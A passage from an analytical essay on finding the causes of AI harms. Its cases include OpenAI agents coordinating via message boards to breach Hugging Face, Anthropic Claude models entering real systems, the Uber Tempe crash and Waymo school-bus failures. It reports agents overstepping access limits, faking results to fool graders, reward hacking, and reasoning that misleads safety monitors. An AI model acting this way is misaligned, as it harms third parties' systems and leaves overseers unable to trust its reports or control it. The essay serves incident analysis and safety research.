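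People also missed chances to stop the attack. An OpenAI team noticed activity on an earlier message board around late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages when they dealt with a related breach in early July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who objected to considering only the last cause in a chain, would probably start with these missed chances.

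### The missing instructions

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises off-limits systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software set-up that customers get could cut this behaviour more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

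This experiment is the most direct test of cause in OpenAI's report. The model's parameters stayed the same and the harm nearly disappeared, so how OpenAI ran the model made a large difference. But the experiment changed the written instructions and the surrounding software together, so it doesn't show which mattered. "Could cut" may also describe the best result rather than the typical one.

This finding differs from xAI's finding about Grok, where the operator's instructions had encouraged the bad behaviour. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they were running without a restraint. A restraint can work well whatever produced the tendency it holds back, so the finding does not rule out training as a cause. It does mean that the same model can be dangerous in a laboratory and much safer in a product, and that a company testing models without the restraint has to rely on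 the test environment to contain them.

A hundredfold reduction might also be less reassuring for a group of agents than for one. About 700 agents joined the attack. If the reduction applied directly to that number, about seven would have joined. The attack might then have failed for lack of helpers, or seven persistent agents might have been enough. We can't determine which from a test that measures one agent at a time.

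### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks.

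METR and OpenAI differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but thought an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail them if they had not obtained the answers as intended. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they had, so the attack resulted partly from a false belief about the grader.

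This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, and it is harder to explain as a narrow habit of looking things up. METR infers the motive mostly from what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and not all of them gave the same reason. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the most common reason was to learn about the scorer, and others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials.

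Some of the agents' conduct doesn't fit simple reward-seeking. Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it thought it had already lost. Many did think so, because they had seen answers they were not supposed to have. Training in teamwork could also have made them willing to put the group's success ahead of their own. The transcripts are compatible with either explanation.

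The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts in the researchers' data contained a faked result, though every fake the researchers saw was a small and obvious trial. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt writes that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI reached a similar view. These findings are evidence against the idea that the agents were hiding a larger plan, at least during the week the researchers studied.

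Greenblatt also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of similar size to the research model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The gap may not be due to the research model's extra training in persistence and teamwork, because each model's share also depends on how many agents ran on it, and neither report includes that number.

### How far the outside review could go

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read in full themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The agreement limited them to what the agents involved did, thought and shared in connection with the attack. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's handling of the affair and its planned remedies. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not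 asked to check it. OpenAI's claims about training, which matter most for deciding between bad data and bad objectives, therefore have no outside check.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that the possibility of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

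One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse METR access next time if it disliked the result. That complaint about the arrangement is fair, but METR did contradict OpenAI on the agents' motive, and much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from METR's report.

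OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. Other critics argue that these events caused one another. A persistent agent given an impossible task keeps working, starts to probe its surroundings, and may then find messages left by other agents. If so, the combination is much less of a coincidence than OpenAI suggests, and fixing the particular faults it found may not prevent the next incident.

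METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which drew on incidents from several sources, provides some support for this from outside OpenAI. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. Neither investigation found agents pursuing anything beyond success in the test. Even if this ordinary explanation is correct, it can still be worrying, because developers train models to pursue success in tests.

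### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth. In every case the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

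The July account called the three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It said Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable given what Claude had been told. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) instead found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

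The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that other organisations' systems then installed. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence of a real system in the results of only 1% of its actions.

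Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. It edited what the model saw just before committing to its plan, then replayed the episode from that point many times. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When an added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead.

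The July explanation is therefore only partly right. The model stopped when it was certain the target was real, so its beliefs mattered. But if an honest mistake had been the whole cause, the model should also have slowed down when it had strong doubts, and it didn't.

The table compares the four cases.

| Model | Trouble with the exercise | How the model described the real systems | What restrained it in replays |
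|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | Unclear whether its route was the intended one | Simulated | A plain statement that the host was real |
| **Internal research model** | Its target shut down partway through | Simulated, until near the end | A permitted way to give up, or certainty that the target was real |
| **Opus 4.7** | It failed to find the answer in about 1,800 actions | Real, but part of the exercise | Signs that it had no permission |
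| **Early Opus 4.6** | It broke its own target and could not quit | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence of this made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The other model had done much the same thing, but evidence that its target was real would have stopped it.

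A single transcript can be misleading. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour may have been mostly luck.

At least three of the exercises had become very hard or impossible by the time the model looked elsewhere, and so had many of OpenAI's. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the set-up kept the exercise running. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to quit without penalty soon after its target went down, the model always took it. In these two cases, the lack of a way to quit seems to have been part of the cause.

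### The search through Claude's training

Anthropic next looked for the origin of the biased reasoning. The reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, although one would expect it to if rewards had taught it. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training, and the rate in the other models was roughly flat or falling. In the most common form, the model decided that a forbidden step was acceptable because the tests would not check for it.

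This is evidence against the simple explanation that the reward taught the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. Anthropic is unsure how the mild forms relate to the severe one, which it never saw in training. Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain the harm either. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, but they took severely harmful actions much less often in its simulated hacking exercise.

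Another clue came from training tasks in which models used imitation websites. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible, and Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or made up data, reasoning correctly that none of it was real. Anthropic suggests that models that spend so much of their training in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would be a fault of inference, because the model drew too broad a lesson from accurate experience. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has not tested it by training a model on fewer simulations.

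The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one with a few of what it calls alignment environments, which are training tasks that reward good conduct, for instance by making a job impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. It trained the other without them. Staff found the version trained without them much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it.

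For the September assessment, Anthropic compared the released model with one trained from the same halfway point on a broader set of alignment environments. A grading model scored severe biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the halfway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the one trained on the broader set. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the early environments was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

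That judgement goes a little beyond the evidence. The better model had a wider set of environments than the ones Anthropic had left out, so its score doesn't show how the rejected version would have done. The released version also added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might make a model continue when it should check, though this is a guess. As in the blackmail tests, the success of a remedy doesn't prove what caused the original behaviour.

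Anthropic concluded that the behaviour in the 2026 incidents had no single root cause. A model that Anthropic trained to cheat attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. This result shows that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the 2026 incidents.

### Why the diagnosis is hard

Several causes were probably each necessary in these cases. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is surely right, but a model that stopped when in doubt would also have done no harm, even with the connection open. In OpenAI's case, the customer set-up might have prevented some 99% of the behaviour. If removing the unsolved tasks would have prevented even half of it, the two shares add up to more than 100%, as in the invented example of bad text and a bad reward. Each company can still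 ask which cause was easiest to fix.

Comparing models doesn't help much either, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. Anthropic's incidents involved models trained months apart on different mixtures of tasks. Its newer models behave better in simulations of the incidents, which the company attributes to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of their training or because they could tell they were being tested.

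The models' own explanations of their behaviour are unreliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it had admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56% of the time. Tools for reading its internal activity gave hints of doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic treats these as weak evidence. The written reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it.

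Different reasons for harmful behaviour call for different repairs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, since the model may have had a harmless reason for it. A simple block may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately evading control will find a way round it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that reporting on such incidents relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

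The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to go further by logging all such incidents and investigating the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would remove the cause. They would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also have models trained with parts of the data removed. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

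Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. This access is much broader than the researchers had at OpenAI, but the terms Anthropic has described don't mention retraining a model.

OpenAI could start from a version of its research model saved before the cheating became common, and repeat the later training with the broken tasks repaired and the loopholes closed. Anthropic's comparison of alignment environments also started from a saved version of a model. OpenAI has stopped all work on its research model and put the saved versions in restricted storage, so only OpenAI can run the experiment or let someone else do it.

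## Robots and driverless cars

Investigators of a driverless car crash often have better evidence than anyone had about the 2026 break-ins. The car may have logged what it detected every fraction of a second, and engineers can rerun the event in simulation with a part changed. But investigators also have more possible causes to check than they would with a chatbot, which is mostly one learned model. A driverless car usually combines learned programs that recognise objects with rules written by engineers, and a person may be supervising it.

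### The hand that seemed to grasp

A simulated robot hand shows how a bad objective can arise from what a human judge can see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that are hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained against that model. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

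Learning from human preferences worked well for some tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

The method failed with the hand, which was supposed to grasp objects. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as though it was grasping. The judges saw a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object can cover the same area as a hand around it. Size gives only a slight clue to depth. If the object were a metre from the camera and the hand 10 centimetres in front of it, the hand would look only about 11% wider than it would at the object's distance.

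The reward model could not correct the judges' mistake. It gives two clips total rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, and predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If people can't tell a real grasp from a fake one, they choose each about half the time, and the formula fits those choices best when *r*₁ equals *r*₂. The agent then gets the same reward for faking a grasp as for making one. Hovering in front of an object is presumably much easier to learn than closing the fingers around it, so the agent is likely to learn the fake first.

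More comparisons from the same camera would have produced more ties, so the fault was in the objective, which rewarded the appearance of a grasp. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, and mentions no change to the learning algorithm. It describes the fix as a solution to this particular problem. A hand that touched an object without holding it might still have fooled the judges.

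### Faces on blocks

The best-known case for blaming a robot's training data is *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, by Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022). They tested a simulated robot arm that followed written commands. Its control program used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had pretrained to match internet pictures with their captions. The team placed blocks with photographs of people's faces in front of the arm and told it, for example, to pack the doctor or the criminal in a brown box. The photographs were plain portraits that did not show a person's job or criminal record.

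The arm should do nothing when given such a command, but it often picked a block. Overall, it chose men about 8% more often than women, and it chose Black women least often. When told to pack the criminal, it chose Black men about 10% more often than White men. For the janitor, it chose Latino men about 10% more often than White men, and for the doctor, it chose women less often than men.

The captions are the most likely cause, because almost nothing but a stereotype could connect these faces with a crime. But Hundt's team tested a finished system and did not retrain CLIP on different captions, so this is a strong inference, not a tested result.

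The stereotypes in CLIP explain only which block the arm picked, not why it picked one at all. The control program was trained on demonstrations in which the object named in the command was always present, so it never learned to pick nothing. Training the arm to leave the blocks alone when a command has no right answer would have prevented this harm without changing CLIP. The stereotypes would have remained, however, and could have affected some other task.

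### Six seconds in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as their example of a chain of causes. Readers can check several of those causes separately in the official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which wrote the report, is a US agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame.

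At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table shows how the system interpreted the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
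| **5.2** | Unknown object | Stationary |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Stationary |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Stationary |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| **1.5** | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path |

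The sensors detected her when she was about 350 feet away and reported no faults, but the software mishandled their readings. It assumed that each kind of object had a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. The software also used an object's past positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she had been moving steadily across the road.

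Uber's software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still infer from their movement that they were crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, either the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but the system did not alert the operator to do so.

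When the second was up, the system calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. By then only 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no input from her at that time.

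### What would have prevented the crash

There is strong evidence that the operator's inattention contributed to the crash. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the edge of the road. Another officer, driving the car slowly, could see her from 637 feet, which takes nearly ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

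The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this brake working, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have done somewhat worse.

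Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described pressure to impress as a reason for switching the brake off. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB a more technical one. The radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which command should take priority, and both systems then ran together. The conflict was apparently real, but Uber could have tried to solve it before testing on public roads.

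Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the crash. But Uber had changed several things at once. The new software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. The simulation therefore shows that better software would have been enough to prevent the crash, but not which change mattered most.

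Some of the changes would probably have done little on their own. A rule about pedestrians away from crossings, for example, would not have applied to a woman the system never classified as a pedestrian.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have helped much either. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Uber's system limited both how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). By a rough calculation, braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. The system would not have done even this, because it did not brake hard for a collision it couldn't avoid. Braking at 7 metres per second squared immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. For that, Uber would have had to remove the delay, the limit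 on build-up and the rule against braking hard for unavoidable collisions.

An attentive operator, the Volvo brake or the later software would each probably have prevented the death or made the collision much less severe, so the shares of blame for the three failures add up to more than 100%. The NTSB named the operator as the probable cause, but this does not rule out that the other two fixes would have worked.

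The NTSB also criticised Uber for creating the conditions in which the operator stopped paying attention. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing them but seldom checked the recordings, though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The Tempe operator had already completed that route 73 times with the system driving. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Her inattention was a fault in how people used the system, but Uber could reasonably have expected it.

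The software's faults are harder to classify as bad data or bad objectives. The changing classifications may have come from a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of people pushing bicycles, but this is a guess. Discarding past positions was a design choice that more data would not have corrected. The delay is closer to a bad objective, because it traded later braking for fewer false alarms. However, engineers wrote that trade-off as a rule, and the car did not learn it from a score.

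### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly failed to stay stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that October after a media report about one such car (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December.

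Waymo gave its explanation in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature that stopped the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off while children could still be crossing.

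The feature had been in earlier releases without causing this behaviour. The new prediction method would presumably have been harmless too without the feature, though the notice includes no test of this. In Waymo's explanation, therefore, the two caused harm only in combination. Waymo's fix kept the feature but gave priority to staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

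Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, but they kept passing school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

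One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

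In Tempe the supervisor failed to correct the machine, whereas here the car had stopped correctly and then committed a violation because of the supervisor's answer. With a correct answer, it would presumably have stayed where it was. But a car that could recognise the signals reliably would not have needed to ask. Waymo seems to have thought that its cars needed more examples of the signals, as it said in a statement published in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. A shortage of training data is therefore a plausible contributing cause, though the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the incident.

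On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, and that it wanted to find out what caused them. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The regulator's figure is a good reason to doubt that the fault in the recall notice explains everything. It doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the later incidents may have occurred over a longer period. A fair test would compare incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).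 That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

### Language models in control of robots

The faults in the Uber and Waymo cars were largely specific to driving. A robot that runs on a general language model can also inherit faults from the text and rewards used to train the model, even if nobody trained it for use in robots.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave several general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

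In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on a range of robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. They varied how the models controlled the robots, from commanding the motors directly to issuing higher-level instructions.

A robot controlled by a language model may act on prejudices the model has learned. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on decisions a robot might have to make, such as how close to stand to a person, whom to rescue and how to help at home. Some models rated mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy. Like the arm that sorted faces, they had no sound basis for their judgements. Some models also accepted dangerous instructions they should have refused, including taking away a person's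 mobility aid. The study tested the models' decisions, not robots in homes, so it doesn't show how often a finished product would cause harm. Researchers have also induced robots controlled by language models to take harmful actions, so misuse is a risk too.

The cause of such a failure may be easier to find than it was in Tempe in one respect, because engineers can put a different language model in the same robot, keep the sensors and hand-written rules fixed, and see whether the harm goes away. If it does, they still have to find out whether the first model's training text, its rewards or what it inferred from them was responsible.

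Hand-written limits on speed and force could prevent some injuries, whether bad data or a bad objective was at fault. They would need retesting with each new model, since Waymo's rule against blocking buses caused no known trouble until the company changed the software that predicted how buses would move.

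## Where safety work should go

Limiting a robot's speed can prevent an injury even if no one knows why the robot moved as it did. Most safety work targets a particular cause of harm, so the kind of work needed depends on which explanation of the harm is correct.

| Where the fault lies | Recommended work | Who can do most of it | What the work can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Limit access, check who is asking, monitor accounts | The company running the model, the police | Harm that no user asked for |
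| **Training data** | Filter out bad text, add good examples | The developer, data suppliers | Behaviour that later rewards teach |
| **Objective** | Improve graders, repair RL environments | The developer | Situations with no grader |
| **Inference** | Vary the training, test in unfamiliar situations | The developer, outside testers | Situations nobody thought to vary |

### Remedies that do not match the cause

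A remedy from one row of the table can work on a fault from another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) changed the training data to limit misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The developer of such a model can't close an attacker's account, and a little further training is often enough for an attacker to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

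The team pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text without material that might help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged suspect documents using a list of technical terms, and in some versions a classifier then decided which of those to remove. To simulate an attack, the team trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

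The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, for instance from a search tool. But the result shows that filtering training data can reduce the risk of harm even when bad data isn't the cause. The text the team removed was presumably mostly accurate, and the harm would have come from the user.

Good examples can also repair faults that bad text did not cause. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice's team removed most of the text about AI from one model's training data, and the model still often chose the bad action. Stories about harmful AI can't explain many of those choices, though guessing may explain some. A model trained on the filtered data plus invented documents about well-behaved AI did far better, about as well as a model trained on the same documents and unfiltered data.

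The 2026 cyber incidents include misaligned behaviour that a defence against misuse would have stopped. The recklessness and biased reasoning in Anthropic's incidents were faults in the model. But Claude Fable 5 ships with classifiers meant to stop customers using it for prohibited hacking, and Anthropic found that these would have blocked all three main incidents. Such a classifier can recognise an attack whether it originates with the user or the model. It would not stop a model from flattering people or faking a result, because neither looks like hacking.

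Anthropic has also found a way to make bad examples less harmful without removing them. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for the misbehaviour that the examples show. A model trained this way on demonstrations of cheating on programming tests did not learn to cheat. The method probably works because the request changes what the model infers from the examples. Training on insecure code was nearly harmless for the same reason when the user had asked for it. Inoculation prompting is probably less useful against cheats that the developer hasn't noticed.

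Finding the cause still matters, because a remedy that doesn't fix it leaves a fault that can cause harm wherever the remedy is absent. For example, Anthropic had switched off its classifiers for the tests that went wrong.

### Dividing a year's work

The largest cause of harm isn't always the best one to work on first. Suppose a company's models cause 100 harmful incidents a year, 60 from faulty rewards and 20 from misuse. A year's work on rewards would prevent 6 incidents, while the same amount of work on access controls would prevent 10 by reducing misuse. The company should therefore start with misuse, even though it causes fewer incidents.

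The priority may change after a year. Ten incidents of misuse remain, and if another year's work halves them again, it prevents only 5. Work on rewards would still prevent 6, so the company should switch to that.

This count treats all incidents as equally bad. Suppose instead that misuse is as hard to reduce as faulty rewards, so that a year's work on access controls would prevent only 2 incidents. The company should then work on faulty rewards if it goes by count alone. But if the average case of misuse does ten times as much damage as other incidents, preventing 2 cases of misuse is worth as much as preventing 20 other incidents, and the company should again put misuse first.

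A company would struggle to find real figures for this calculation. When two faults do most of their harm together, the value of repairing one depends on whether the other has already been repaired. In the earlier invented example of bad text and a bad reward, cleaning up the text reduced harm from 40% to 5%. Repairing the reward afterwards would remove only 4 more percentage points, but repairing it first would have removed 35. The worst harms may also not have happened yet, in which case a count of past incidents leaves them out.

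Even rough figures would be more useful than ranking causes by size, because the company would have to estimate how much its work is likely to achieve. People who agree about the causes but disagree about what to do often disagree about that estimate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Neither company has published a calculation like this, but their plans give some idea of their priorities. Fortune (2026) reported that both had named their RL environments as a source of the problem.

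OpenAI announced changes to both pretraining and reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In pretraining, it is adding material about the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access, and covering the model's values in a wider range of situations. It is also tightening its filters for synthetic text that could introduce or reinforce misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, it is more widely using alignment reward models, which score whether behaviour is safe as well as whether the task succeeded. It has also promised thresholds for intervening in a training run. Depending on the severity of the misbehaviour, staff would contain it immediately, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next one.

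OpenAI is also working on detection. It uses monitors to check models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test is a useful check on the monitor, but its designers already knew about the attack. OpenAI gives no comparable figures for the changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning.

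Anthropic had begun repairing its RL environments before it knew of its own incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restored a version saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

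By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after repairs. The review was still imperfect, and Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

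After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect escape attempts. It has also been adding alignment environments, which are tasks that reward good conduct.

Each new reward for good behaviour is another proxy, so any of them could be exploited as the honesty reward was. OpenAI's alignment reward models may likewise help only up to a point, like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

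### The argument for putting objectives first

Anthropic gives the most direct reason for prioritising objectives. It reports that training environments that allow or require cheating are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior", and it has evidence that outsiders lack. Its experiment with 80 hackable environments supports the claim, but the experiment shows what many such environments can do, and a normal training run contains fewer.

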